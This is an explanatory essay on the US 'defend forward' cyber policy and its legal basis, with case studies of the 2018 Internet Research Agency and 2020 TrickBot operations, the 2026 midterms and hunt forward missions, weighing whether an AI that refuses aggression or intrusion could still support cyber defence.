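# Cyber "defend forward" operations and whether AI barred from aggression could still defend

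## Defend forward and what a rule against aggression would forbid

Defend forward is the United States policy of stopping hostile cyber activity at or near its source, outside American networks. The Department of Defense made the policy public in 2018, and US Cyber Command carries out most of the operations. Its operators enter computers abroad without the owners' consent, study the people preparing an attack, and sometimes disable their tools or cut their connections before the attack arrives. The department regards this as defence, but the owner of the computer may well regard it as an attack or the first stage of one.

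AI systems can now find software flaws and automate parts of an intrusion, and the American military and intelligence agencies want them for this work. In late August 2026 Tim Kosiba, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, said his agency wanted access to "all the models", according to Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*. Suppose the supplier of one of those models has made it refuse to take part in aggression, and an operator asks it to break into a foreign server that is the source of an attack on an American hospital. Whether the model should refuse depends on what counts as aggression in cyberspace, and defend forward makes that hard to define.

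### Where a defender can act, and what it can do there

A defender can act in its own networks, in the adversary's, or in third-party networks, which the attacker uses but neither side owns. Hacked home routers are the usual example. A foreign intelligence service takes over thousands of them and sends its traffic through them, so that an attack on a power company in Texas seems to come from a house in Ohio. Rented servers in neutral countries serve the same purpose. The head of Cyber Command, Rudd (2026), told senators in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* that foreign adversaries often work through American-owned systems without the owners' knowledge.

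In any of these places, the defender can observe, which leaves data and systems working as before, or mount an effects operation, which alters, disrupts or destroys them.

| Where the defender acts | Observing | Producing effects |
|---|---|---|
| Its own networks | Searching logs for signs of an intruder | Isolating an infected machine and deleting the malware |
| Third-party networks | Watching an attacker's traffic pass through a hacked router | Removing the malware from the router, so that the attacker loses the use of it |
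| The adversary's networks | Copying attack tools and lists of targets before anyone uses them | Wiping a server, or blocking its access to the internet |

An intrusion means entering a computer or network without its owner's consent, whatever the purpose. Nearly everything in the bottom row is an intrusion, and so is much of the middle row. On a hunt forward mission, a Cyber Command team searches a partner state's networks for intruders at that state's invitation. These missions take place abroad and serve the policy of defending forward, but they are not intrusions because the partner state consents. Rudd reports more than two dozen of them in 2025.

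The two columns are harder to tell apart than the three rows. An operator who can copy a file can usually delete it as well, and the hidden software that keeps the operator's access open already changes the machine slightly. A state may also enter a system in peacetime to be able to disrupt it later. This is called pre-positioning, and at the moment of entry it looks just like espionage. The result is the cybersecurity dilemma, in which an intrusion made for defence looks to its target like preparation for attack.

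### From restraint to contact at the source

Secretary of Defense Robert Gates ordered the creation of Cyber Command in June 2009. Its commander also directs the NSA, an arrangement the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) calls "dual-hatted". The same general therefore runs an intelligence agency that breaks into foreign networks to collect information and a military command that may break in to alter them.

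For most of its first decade, the command worked under tight rules. President Obama's directive of October 2012, known as PPD-20 and leaked by Edward Snowden the following year, required several departments to review proposed operations and the president to approve any that were likely to have significant consequences. The Pentagon also said in its 2015 cyber strategy that the United States would, as a matter of principle, exhaust network defence and law enforcement options before turning to a cyber operation.

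This caution rested on a theory of deterrence borrowed from the nuclear age. The government would protect its networks as well as it could, keep its offensive capabilities in reserve, and threaten to punish anyone who attacked. Under this theory, a cyber operation abroad was exceptional, and its main danger was escalation.

The threat may have deterred the attacks it was designed to prevent, since no state has blacked out American cities. But there were many less severe intrusions. North Korean hackers wrecked Sony Pictures' computers in 2014. In 2015 the government discovered that intruders, whom officials linked to China, had taken the personnel records of more than 21 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. Russian military intelligence stole and published Democratic Party emails during the 2016 election. The United States responded with indictments, sanctions and the expulsion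 of diplomats, but the intrusions continued.

In spring 2018, Cyber Command published a vision document, *Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority*, in which it undertook to act "as close as possible to the origin of adversary activity" and to contest adversaries continuously. That September, the Defense Department adopted the idea in its new cyber strategy, promising to "defend forward to disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", including activity below the level of armed conflict. Including that activity was the main break with 2015 policy, because a policy of responding to ordinary espionage, theft and meddling can apply on any day, without an armed attack to trigger it.

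Defend forward, the department's policy, is easily confused with persistent engagement, a term from the same period for Cyber Command's practice under that policy. Persistent engagement means operating continuously against adversaries in cyberspace instead of occasionally responding to attacks.

### The argument for persistence

Three scholars supplied most of the reasoning. Richard Harknett, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, spent a year as scholar-in-residence at Cyber Command and the NSA. Michael Fischerkeller works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that serves the Pentagon. Emily Goldman led the team that wrote the 2018 vision. Fischerkeller and Harknett argued against deterrence in a 2017 article, *Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace*, and all three set out the full theory in their 2022 book, *Cyber Persistence Theory*.

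They start from how networks are built. On land, borders and distance separate states, and a state can be at peace simply because nobody crosses its borders. In cyberspace, every connected system can be reached from every other, and all of them run software with flaws that somebody will eventually find. States are therefore in constant contact whether they want to be or not. Rudd's account is consistent with this. He told the senators that his command is in "daily contact" with malicious actors, some of whom work for states.

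They argue that constant contact leads to constant exploitation. A state that finds a flaw in a rival's systems can use it at once, at little expense, and usually without having to threaten or fight anybody. They call this a fait accompli, a term from diplomacy, because the attacker takes what it wants without bargaining and the victim learns of it later. They think deterrence is the wrong tool mainly because a deterrent threat is meant to persuade an opponent not to start something, and here the opponent started long ago and has not stopped.

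Most of the policy depends on the claim that small gains accumulate. One stolen aircraft design does not alter the balance of power, and no government would go to war over it. But thousands of thefts over fifteen years might alter that balance, even if no single theft was grave enough to answer with force. North Korea's theft of cryptocurrency is perhaps the clearest case. Each theft is a crime against an exchange or its customers, but Rudd notes that together they support the regime's nuclear weapons and missile programmes. If strategic losses can happen this way, a state that reserves its strength for responding to armed attacks is guarding against the less likely way of losing.

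The three authors conclude that security comes from holding the initiative. Flaws keep appearing, so no advantage lasts, and the side that anticipates the next exploitation and acts first does better. It might patch the hole before the rival finds it, publish the rival's tools to make them less useful, or keep the rival's staff busy repairing their own systems. A state that waits for the attack before responding gives up the initiative.

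The obvious worry is escalation. Fischerkeller and Harknett argued in 2019 that states have tacitly agreed to compete hard in cyberspace but stay below the level of armed conflict, and that repeated contact teaches them where the limits are. They called this "agreed competition". Jason Healey, a Columbia University scholar and former White House official, was less sure. He pointed out the same year in the *Journal of Cybersecurity* that supporters of persistent engagement expect friction to calm an adversary, but that it might equally provoke the adversary to do more. The disagreement is empirical, and there is little evidence on whether the doctrine works.

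Constant contact and accumulating gains are reasons for a defender to take the initiative, but they do not show that it should do so in other people's networks. A defender that finds and repairs its own flaws faster than anyone can exploit them also has the initiative. The case for intrusion needs a further premise, that work on one's own networks cannot keep up. This was easy to believe in 2018, when skilled people were scarce and the number of flaws was enormous. But the premise depends on how fast flaws can be fixed relative to how fast they can be found, and AI changes both speeds.

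### Who may order an intrusion

A doctrine of daily operations could not run on case-by-case approval by the president. Two changes in 2018 removed the obstacle.

In August of that year President Trump replaced Obama's directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), whose text is secret. According to the Congressional Research Service, a Joint Staff official reportedly described it as delegating to the Secretary of Defense "certain cyberspace authorities to do cyber effects operations for a particular mission". This suggests that the secretary receives authority for a mission and can then approve individual operations within it without a full review of each one by other departments.

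Congress made the other change in section 1632 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. American law defines covert action as activity meant to influence conditions abroad while the government's role stays hidden, and it requires a written presidential finding and a report to the intelligence committees for each one. The law exempts "traditional military activities", but lawyers had argued for years about whether a secret cyber operation far from any battlefield could qualify. Congress declared that it does, and expressly included clandestine operations short of hostilities and operations to prepare the environment for a later conflict. The military can therefore conduct these operations in peacetime without a presidential finding, although it must still notify the armed services committees of sensitive ones, generally within 48 hours.

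Congress went further in section 1642 of the same act. If Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an active, systematic and ongoing campaign of cyberattacks against the United States, the president and the secretary may direct Cyber Command to take proportional action in foreign cyberspace to disrupt it.

In a speech on 22 September 2026, Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's senior civilian official for cyber policy, still traced the department's posture to these changes, specifically to the military gaining authority to run cyber operations as a traditional military activity (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*).

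All of these are domestic instruments that settle who in Washington may order an intrusion. They do not affect whether the target country has a legal complaint. An AI system that checked only for proper American authorisation would approve every operation the American chain of command approved.

### The policy since 2023

The Biden administration kept defend forward. The Pentagon used the phrase again in its 2023 cyber strategy and concluded from five years of operations that cyber capabilities held only in reserve deter very little on their own. The White House also devoted a pillar of its separate national strategy that year to disrupting attackers. For that reason, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) considers the next national strategy's confrontational tone more novel than its emphasis on disruption.

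That next strategy, *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, appeared on 6 March 2026. In it the White House promised to use defensive and offensive operations together to "detect, confront, and defeat cyber adversaries before they breach" American systems. It also reserved the right to respond outside cyberspace; TechRadar's *‘American Power will finally stand up in cyberspace’* quotes it as saying "We will not confine our responses to the “cyber” realm". The Strategist's *Washington’s 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* (2026), a commentary from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues that the strategy differs from earlier practice mainly in its candour. On this reading, Washington now openly describes operations it had conducted since 2018 under a mostly defensive label.

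That seems right for the operations against hackers, but Rudd credits the March strategy with giving his command "additional operational latitude", so it has also had some practical effect. Cyber Command reportedly carried out 8,000 missions in 2025. That total doesn't show how many were intrusions, or how many intrusions had effects, but it is hard to reconcile with the older picture of a cyber operation as a rare event that a president weighs in person. Officials want more, and Sutton said in her September speech that the demand for cyber operations "far exceeds the supply we have".

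The purpose of these operations has also widened. Sutton described a shift from using cyber only against other hackers to using it as an integrated tool of warfare, for instance to deny an enemy its data before a physical attack. Rudd praised his command's part in Operation Absolute Resolve, the raid that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. President Trump and others attributed the power cuts during that raid to a cyberattack, but experts who spoke to Otto's publication, CyberScoop, thought the visible physical strikes alone could explain them. Whatever caused the outages, seizing a foreign head of state is a very different purpose from stopping malicious activity at its source. The same command does both, which matters for any supplier that wants to support only one of them.

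A new Pentagon strategy, the first since 2023, was due in September 2026. Defense One reported at the start of that month that it would probably come out the following week, with an action plan, though two of its three anonymous sources warned that the date might slip. It seems to have slipped, since there is no public sign of the document as of early October. Sutton spoke at a conference on 10 September and again on the 22nd, and neither Otto nor MeriTalk's *DOD Looks to Scale, Reward Its Top Cyber Talent* mentions a published strategy in covering her remarks.

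It is therefore unknown whether the term "defend forward" will survive, but the ideas behind it look likely to, because the officials building the next policy still use the language of 2018 even where they leave out that phrase. In testimony reported by The Record, Sutton said the strategy's three priorities were to integrate cyber operations into every domain of warfare, to reorganise the force, and to "gain strategic advantage below the level of armed conflict". The third priority repeats persistence theory almost word for word. Rudd's statement similarly describes daily contact and the aim of constraining the adversary's "freedom of maneuver".

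### Force, aggression and trespass

A rule against aggression could take its meaning from international law, which has several thresholds. They catch very different amounts of cyber activity.

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. It does not define force, and its drafters in 1945 had armies in mind. Most governments and scholars now judge a cyber operation by its scale and effects, so it is a use of force if the same harm done with bombs would be. In 2012 Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, gave the standard American examples: an operation that triggers a nuclear meltdown, one that opens a dam above a populated area, and one that disables air traffic control so that planes crash. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, records its experts' agreement that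 Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, was a use of force. They could agree on very few other real cases. Stealing data is generally held to fall below the threshold, as is knocking a website offline for a day. The status of operations that disable important systems without breaking anything is disputed.

Aggression is narrower still, because UN General Assembly resolution 3314 of December 1974 defines it as the use of *armed* force by a state against the sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence of another state, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN Charter. Article 3 lists examples, including invasion, bombardment, blockade and the use of "any weapons" against another state's territory. The list is not exhaustive, so a sufficiently destructive cyber operation could also qualify. Article 2 makes the first use of armed force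 in breach of the Charter prima facie evidence of aggression, but it lets the Security Council find otherwise, for example because the consequences were not grave enough.

Almost nothing in the table of places and acts is aggression under this definition. Copying an adversary's tools, deleting malware from a router and wiping a hacker's server are not uses of armed force. An AI system that refused only aggression as resolution 3314 defines it could take part in nearly all of what the United States has publicly described as defending forward, though it would have to refuse an operation to open the dam.

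Many people who want a rule against aggression would find that far too permissive, and they might turn to sovereignty, the principle that a state has authority over its own territory. If American soldiers walked into a data centre in another country and copied the disks, they would plainly violate that country's sovereignty. Governments disagree about whether soldiers who copied the same disks over the internet from Maryland would also violate it.

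The British government takes the most permissive position. Jeremy Wright, then Attorney General, said in 2018 that the general principle of sovereignty does not create a specific rule against cyber operations. In his view, the law forbids the use of force and coercive intervention in another state's own affairs, such as its elections, but allows intrusions that involve neither. Paul Ney, general counsel of the US Defense Department, came close to this position in 2020. He found too little consistent state practice to conclude that customary law generally prohibits operations in another state's networks without its consent.

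France published the opposite view in 2019, and its defence ministry treats any unauthorised penetration of French systems by another state as a breach of sovereignty. The African Union, which has 55 member states, took a similar line in 2024, saying that unauthorised access is unlawful however little harm it does. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts took a position in between. They held that a remote operation violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage or loss of function, or interferes with the work of government, but they could not agree about milder operations. They also held that peacetime espionage is not unlawful in itself, though the methods used might be.

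A state that has suffered an unlawful act may respond with a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that is permitted because it aims to make the wrongdoer stop. On the French view, an intrusion into the attacker's network might be justified as a countermeasure. But a countermeasure must respond to a wrong that has already happened, and it must target the state responsible. Defend forward aims to act before the breach, often in third countries whose governments have done nothing wrong. Governments that accept the French view would therefore consider much of defend forward unlawful, with no ready excuse. Those that accept the British view would consider most of it lawful to begin with, and neither group would call it aggression.

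### The constraint and the case against it

An anti-aggression constraint is a limit that makes an AI system refuse to take part in aggression. The developer can train the model to decline certain requests, or the supplier can set the limit outside the model, through its terms of use or controls on who gets access to which capabilities. This difference matters for government customers, who can renegotiate a contract but would need the model retrained to remove a trained refusal.

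The definition leaves open what aggression means, and what the rule forbids depends largely on that choice. A constraint tied to resolution 3314 would hardly ever apply, while one tied to intrusion would forbid almost all of defend forward, along with the ordinary foreign work of every intelligence service. An intermediate rule could forbid effects but allow observation, or allow effects on third-party routers but not on government systems. Each version requires the AI system to know things such as who owns a machine, whether the owner has agreed, or what will happen when a process stops. An AI agent working at a command line often can't see any of this, and the commands that list the files on a remote computer are the same whether the purpose is spying, sabotage or repair.

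It is also hard to exempt defence by supplying the system only to defensive teams. Army Cyber Command has been building a workforce of AI agents since April 2026. In October its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said it is applying them to missions to "operate and secure the network, defend the network, or attack the network", according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). He added that, for now, a human checks all of their work.

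At the same event the Army's principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, came close to stating the main objection to any such constraint, unilateral disadvantage, which is that a state whose AI refuses certain acts will lose to rivals whose AI does not. "No matter what we do from a policy or regulatory standpoint", he said, bad actors might use AI to do harm, so American defenders and operators must have the advantage of the same technology. Pugh was arguing for faster adoption, however, and did not discuss models that refuse.

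The strongest form of the objection starts from the premises of persistence theory and adds machine speed. Rivals are inside American networks every day. They keep what they gain there, because no single gain is large enough to justify a response that would make them give it back. A state that operates only in its own networks must close every hole, since a rival needs only one, and it learns about a new weapon only when it is hit. With AI, the rival can search for holes around the clock and exploit each within hours, so a defender who may not look inside the rival's networks falls further behind as AI improves. The rival also has no reason to match American restraint, because it cannot inspect what a model on a secret American network will refuse to do. If it could, it would know exactly which of its own servers were safe. On this argument, constraining one side does not reduce the total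 aggression in cyberspace, and the constrained side suffers more of it.

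## The 2018 and 2020 operations against a Russian troll farm and a criminal botnet

The results of past operations help show what a state would lose by refusing to break into foreign networks. Cyber Command mounted two of its best-known operations to protect American elections. In November 2018 it reportedly cut a Russian propaganda company off the internet during the midterm vote, and in autumn 2020 it reportedly disrupted a criminal network of hijacked computers before the presidential election. The command has not published how it carried out either operation, so the details come mostly from unnamed officials, the Russian side and private security researchers.

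### The troll farm in St Petersburg

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a St Petersburg company that paid people to pose as Americans online. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a catering magnate close to President Putin, financed it. In 2016 its staff posted about race and other divisive subjects to set Americans against one another. Russian military intelligence separately stole the Democratic emails and, according to Salon's *The next election could be less secure* (2026), probed the election systems of all 50 states, though there is no evidence that it altered votes. In 2018, US officials worried most that the trolls would spread false stories while votes were being counted, to cast doubt on the result.

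In October 2018, Barnes (2018) reported in The New York Times that Cyber Command was warning individual Russian operatives that Americans had identified them and were tracking their work. On election day, 6 November, it blocked the Internet Research Agency's internet access. The Los Angeles Times (2019), running the Washington Post's report, said the block lasted through the vote and "a day or so afterward". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump confirms cyberattack on Russian trolls to deter them during 2018 midterms* (2020) cited officials who said it lasted several days. No official has confirmed either figure on the record.

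President Trump's part is also unclear. Officials told the Post that this was the command's first use of the authorities that he and Congress had granted it that year. The Washington Times (2019) cited an NBC report that he had personally approved the operation. When a columnist asked him in July 2020 whether he had authorised it, he said "Correct". But The New York Times' *Trump Claims Credit for 2018 Cyberattack on Russia* (2020) said that until then there had been no evidence that he knew of it in advance. The accounts might be consistent if he approved a campaign to protect the midterms and let commanders choose the targets, as NSPM-13 seems to allow.

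The fullest technical account comes from the target's side. The Federal News Agency (FAN), a news outlet in Prigozhin's network, said the attack came on 5 November, the day before the vote. According to Meduza's *News agency tied to Russia's ‘troll factory’ says it was targeted* (2019), FAN reported that the attackers had disabled two of the four hard drives in an office server and erased servers that FAN rented in Sweden and Estonia. FAN said they got in when an employee connected an infected iPhone to his work computer. According to the longer passage that Global Voices translated, the computer then downloaded what looked like system updates, and the attackers took control of it remotely and moved into the rest of the office network.

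FAN called the attack a "complete failure" and said it had stayed online, but sources inside the troll farm told the BBC's Russian service that the attack had wiped the servers of the IRA's American department. FAN had obvious reasons to play down the damage, and Washington has never confirmed FAN's description of it. If that description is right, the operation destroyed data as well as interrupting a connection, and some of that data was on rented machines in Estonia, an American ally. The damage would still be far below the threshold for aggression, but many governments would call it a breach of sovereignty.

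An AI told to refuse intrusion would have declined to take over the employee's computer through his phone, along with other steps that depended on unauthorised access, such as disabling the office drives and erasing the rented servers. Whether it would have declined to cut the internet connection depends on the method, which is not public. Operators can cut an office off from the inside, by disabling its equipment, or from the outside, by flooding its connection with junk traffic. Flooding is an effects operation, but it doesn't enter anybody's computer, so a rule that mentions only intrusion would allow it. The rule would probably also allow the October warnings if they were ordinary messages, although identifying the operatives may have required an intrusion.

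### TrickBot

A botnet is a group of computers that someone has infected with malware and controls together, usually without their owners noticing. The infected machines regularly contact a command server, which sends them instructions and collects any data they steal. If they lose contact with the server, the malware stays on them but its operators can no longer direct it. Defenders therefore tend to target the servers, since there are far fewer of them than infected machines.

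TrickBot was reportedly the largest botnet in the world in 2020. Nakashima (2020), in *Cyber Command has sought to disrupt the world’s largest botnet*, reported that it comprised at least a million computers and was run by Russian-speaking criminals. They used it to steal financial data and to install ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security feared that a ransomware attack on the offices that keep voter rolls might cause confusion or long queues on election day, 3 November. In September, ransomware delivered through TrickBot had already locked the systems of Universal Health Services, which runs more than 400 facilities in the United States and Britain, and its staff had gone back to paper records.

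On 22 September, researchers who monitored TrickBot noticed that somebody had hacked its command servers and sent all the infected computers an update that disconnected them from the servers. It happened again on 1 October. KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported that somebody had also added millions of false records of new victims to TrickBot's database, presumably to make the real ones harder to find. Four unnamed officials then told the Post that Cyber Command was behind the campaign. The command declined to comment.

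The government has not said who approved the TrickBot operation. General Paul Nakasone, then head of Cyber Command, had said in August 2020 that a secure election was his top priority. Section 1642 does not obviously extend to a criminal gang, so the operation more likely rested on NSPM-13. Chesney (2020) noted in *Persistently Engaging TrickBot* that this appeared to be the first time the command had disrupted a non-state group outside a war.

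TrickBot recovered quickly. Its operators were restoring service by the day after the first disruption, according to Mark Arena of the security company Intel 471. The second annoyed them enough that some typed to one another in capital letters. Alex Holden, whose company Hold Security was also watching, said most activity resumed within two or three days. Vumetric's *TrickBot botnet targeted in takedown operations, no impact seen* (2020) reports that Vitali Kremez, another researcher, also said the group had recovered and adapted quickly. The update went to the whole botnet, but there is no official figure for how many machines it took effect on.

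Here an AI told to refuse intrusion would have declined to break into the command servers. It should also have declined to send the update, even if someone else had given it the servers' passwords, because the update changed how computers in homes and offices worked without their owners' consent. Some of those computers were in the United States. Most of the owners would presumably have been glad of the help, but under a rule that depends on consent, that doesn't matter unless somebody, such as a judge, can consent for them. The false database records are harder to classify. They were part of the intrusion if the operators wrote them into the database from inside, but if the operators imitated newly infected machines from outside, that was deception, which a ban on intrusion does not cover.

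### Microsoft's route to the same servers

On 12 October 2020 Microsoft announced that it was also acting against TrickBot. It had studied the malware to find the internet addresses of the command servers, then obtained an order from a federal court in Virginia against the companies that hosted them. CyberScoop reported that Microsoft cut off the criminals' access to content on the servers and blocked their attempts to buy new servers. Microsoft had previously used court orders this way against hackers accused of working from North Korea and Russia.

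Eight days later, Microsoft reported that it had disabled 120 of the 128 servers it had identified, or 94 percent. These included 62 of the 69 in use at the start and 58 of the 59 that the criminals had tried to bring online since. The seven original servers still running were hijacked household and office devices, which no hosting company could simply switch off. This is Microsoft's own count, and it covers servers, not infected computers or ransomware attacks. By this account, Microsoft's effort was more sustained than Cyber Command's two disruptions. Microsoft kept looking for replacement servers and taking them down, which is close to what persistence theory recommends, but it did not break into them.

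Its success did not end TrickBot either. On 28 October, less than a week before the election, the FBI and other federal agencies warned American hospitals of an imminent ransomware threat and named TrickBot among the tools involved. The gang did not retire the malware until early 2022.

An AI barred from intrusion could have done nearly all of Microsoft's technical work. It could have analyzed malware samples, mapped the servers, prepared the evidence for the judge and watched for replacement servers. A state that adopted such an AI could still have disrupted TrickBot, possibly more effectively than by intrusion, based on the published figures.

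The comparison only partly applies to the IRA. A court in Virginia can order an American hosting company to switch off a server, but it has no power over a company's office internet connection in St Petersburg. American platforms could still close the trolls' accounts. On the eve of the 2018 vote, Facebook blocked about 115 accounts on Facebook and Instagram after a tip from law enforcement, and later said they might have been connected to the IRA. That reduced the trolls' access to American readers without touching a Russian computer. But new accounts are easy to open, and the platforms could close only the ones they found.

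### Time bought and costs imposed

Supporters of both operations say they delayed their targets when it mattered. At a Senate hearing in February 2019, Senator Mike Rounds suggested to Nakasone that it was no coincidence the midterms had gone smoothly (Nakashima, 2019, *U.S. Cyber Force Credited With Helping Stop Russia From Undermining Midterms*). Trump went further the following year and said "we stopped it". The officials who discussed TrickBot were more modest. They hoped to keep its operators busy with repairs for a while, but did not expect to dismantle the botnet permanently.

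Critics answer that the effects were brief and did the opponent no lasting harm. Thomas Rid of Johns Hopkins University called the IRA operation a "pinprick", in a comment that Sophos reproduced. Jensen (2019), in *Waging war against the troll farms*, worried that shutting down a troll factory for a few days could have much larger consequences later. Russian officials cited the attack in support of a bill to give the state more control over the country's internet, but a legislator had introduced that bill in December 2018, two months before the operation became public. The bill's explanatory note attributes the need for it to the general aggressiveness of the American cyber strategy, so the attack gave the bill's supporters another argument but probably didn't prompt it.

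Both sides could be right, because an operation can usefully disrupt an opponent for two days without doing it lasting harm. The Cipher Brief's *Taking Down Russian Trolls is My Kind of Cyber Attack* defended the 2018 operation as a direct way to stop an adversary rather than deter it. But Nakasone described persistent engagement as a way to place a cumulative burden on adversaries. If a target recovers in days and carries on as before, little of that burden accumulates, and Cyber Command would have to repeat the operation before every important date.

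Even the narrower claim is hard to establish for 2018. *What to Make of Cyber Command's Operation Against the Internet Research Agency* (Buchanan, 2019) gave three possible explanations for Russia's relative quiet that year. Russia may have relied on the IRA alone and been stopped by Cyber Command. It may have planned a wider campaign, all of which the command stopped, partly through operations that remain secret. Or it may have chosen to hold back, perhaps to save its effort for 2020. Buchanan thought public information was not enough to tell which explanation was right. He also doubted Rounds's claim that the command had prevented "very serious cyber incursions", since hackers targeting election systems would almost certainly have broken in months before polling day.

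Better evidence could come from social media companies, which keep records of what accounts post. Daily counts for accounts later traced to the IRA would show whether activity fell on 6 November and whether it moved elsewhere. Learning what the trolls had intended to do would require their instructions for election week, which American intelligence may have, since the operation was reportedly built on NSA intelligence. To judge the lasting damage, researchers would want to know how long the IRA took to return to its earlier output and how many staff it lost, preferably compared with a similar group that nobody had attacked.

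The useful measures for TrickBot are new infections and ransomware attacks per day, before and after each disruption. The counts would have to include the gang's other malware, because a criminal who loses one way into a victim's network may use another. Evidence of a planned attack on an election office would help the defenders' case most, but Nakashima's 2020 report mentions none.

The 2018 operation was also better timed. The IRA lost its internet connection during the days when a false story about the vote count could have done most harm. TrickBot was largely working again by about 4 October, a month before the election. The claim that the operations delayed an adversary at a critical moment is therefore plausible for the troll farm but weak for the botnet, where Microsoft's later action covered more of the critical period. The public evidence supports the critics on whether either operation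 did its target lasting damage.

### The 2026 midterms

The task force behind these efforts began in 2018 as the Russia Small Group, a joint team of Cyber Command and the NSA, and later became the Election Security Group. *US cyber team hasn’t been activated yet to protect midterm elections* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported that the task force oversaw operations against Iranian hackers who had meddled in the 2020 election and against Russian companies that aimed propaganda at voters in 2024. In past election years it was normally staffed and briefing Congress by spring, but on 28 April 2026 Rudd told senators he did not know whether anyone had set it up yet.

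By then the administration had closed or shrunk several offices that tracked foreign influence. In 2025 it had also stopped funding the centre that local election officials used to share warnings about cyber threats. None of this work involves intrusion, and even the strictest constraint on an AI would have allowed it.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on election threats on 22 September 2026, six weeks before the vote, and the Pentagon released it on the 28th. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Directs Cyber Command, Defense Intelligence to Defend 2026 Elections*, he addressed it to the heads of Cyber Command, the NSA and two other defence intelligence agencies, and called protecting the election a "no-fail mission". He told them to prioritise stopping foreign interference, and told Cyber Command to coordinate with the Department of Homeland Security. ExecutiveGov reported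 that the command would use its existing authorities, so the memo seems to have changed priorities but not legal powers. ABC News' *Hegseth directs military cyber forces to use 'every authorized asset'* (2026) described the memo as routine.

In a press release reprinted in Newsroom America's *Hegseth Signs Directive to Defend 2026 Elections From Foreign Threats* (2026), the department promised to "identify, disrupt, and neutralize" foreign interference. An AI barred from intrusion could help with much of the identifying. It could help disrupt and neutralize interference only where operators could act from outside the target's systems, or where a platform or hosting company took the action itself.

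Andrew Schoka, who worked at Cyber Command during the 2020 election, thought the order might have come too late. He told CNN, as reported in Mediafax's *Ordin fără precedent înaintea alegerilor din SUA*, that the group's work takes months of planning and that much of its effect comes well before election day. That fits FAN's account of the 2018 attack, in which the attackers had to infect the right employee's phone before they could do anything else.

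The Pentagon has confirmed no specific operation around the 2026 vote. Just before the vote, it declined to give Fox News details of how it was carrying out the memo, and Cyber Command declined an interview, according to UA.News' *US elections 2026*. The most detailed claim comes from *How the Military Will Hack the Election* (Klippenstein, 2026), which reported in October that a San Antonio unit called Task Force Raider was working against Russian and Chinese influence. Citing documents he had obtained and unnamed officers, Klippenstein described mass text messages sent abroad, deleted social media posts and websites taken offline. These claims need confirmation because they come from a single reporter, and it is not clear which of the activities took place in 2026. An AI that refused intrusion could still have written the text messages, but before helping to remove the posts and websites,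 it would have needed to know whether the companies hosting them had agreed to the removal.

Russian influence operations continued. In late October 2026, a group that researchers call Storm-1516 published two fake videos, probably made with AI, accusing a Democratic Senate candidate. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reported that one video drew about 857,000 views in a day, and that X then suspended the account that first posted them. The group had also spread false videos before the 2024 election, so it survived whatever Cyber Command did that year. It is not public whether the command had targeted this group.

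Chris Krebs led the government's civilian cybersecurity agency until Trump dismissed him in 2020. The day after the vote, he called the election "as secure as any election in the last several years". In an NPR interview carried by KJZZ as *Former CISA Director Chris Krebs discusses the security of the midterm elections* (2026), he credited local election officials and safeguards such as paper records, which allow a hand count if the machines fail. He thought hackers had turned to disinformation because election systems had become hard to break into, and that Russia was also busy with events in France, Poland and Israel.

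## Entering networks with a partner's consent or a court's order

Cyber Command reportedly disrupted TrickBot without permission from any of the machines' owners, and the same seems true of the troll farm. But American agencies also do a good deal of forward defence with permission. Hunt forward teams work at a partner state's invitation, and FBI agents delete malware from privately owned machines under a judge's warrant. The warrant makes the FBI's entry lawful in the United States, but the entry is still an intrusion because the machine's owner has not agreed to it.

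### From an invitation to published malware

A government that wants a hunt forward mission invites Cyber Command and decides which of its networks the Americans may search. The Cyber National Mission Force, the part of the command that tracks particular foreign hacking groups, then sends a team to work on site. The force also carries out pre-emptive operations against adversaries abroad, and the command describes both activities as defensive, according to FedScoop's *Cyber Command has deployed to nations 27 times to help partners*.

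The team looks for intruders that the host's security software has missed. Antivirus programs mostly recognise malware that has already been catalogued, so a hostile state's newest tools can get past them. A person who has followed one Russian unit for years may still recognise its habits, such as making a server contact an unfamiliar address every few hours or using an administrator's account in the middle of the night.

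The findings go to the host, the rest of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and private industry, according to GovCIO Media's *Cyber Command Finishes its First ‘Hunt Forward’ Operation in Latin America*. The command also publishes some of the malware, often by uploading it to VirusTotal, a website where security companies share suspicious files. Antivirus makers can then update their products to detect it, and the attackers have to change or replace the tool wherever they use it. SecurityWeek reported that General Timothy Haugh, who led the command from 2024, told senators the 2023 missions led to the release of more than 90 malware samples.

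A search in Montenegro can therefore help a power company in Ohio. It also gives the United States some of the initiative that persistence theory calls for.

### The team in Ukraine

The best-known mission took place in Ukraine in the weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of 24 February 2022. Most of the public details come from Cyber Command's later account and from interviews with officials. A small team arrived in early December 2021 and soon asked for reinforcements, and the mission became the command's largest of its kind to that point. On 14 January, while the Americans were there, attackers defaced dozens of Ukrainian government websites and released data-destroying malware disguised as ransomware. The team left before the invasion and continued to advise the Ukrainians from outside the country.

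The Financial Times reported in March 2022 that American soldiers and civilians had found and removed a wiper, malware that erases a computer's files, from the network of Ukraine's state railway. Nearly a million people fled by rail in the first ten days of the war, so the wiper could have done great harm had it run. The newspaper also reported that similar malware went unnoticed at the border police and disabled computers at a crossing into Romania while refugees were trying to leave. The report described a wider American effort that began the previous autumn, and it is not clear how much of this work the hunt forward team did.

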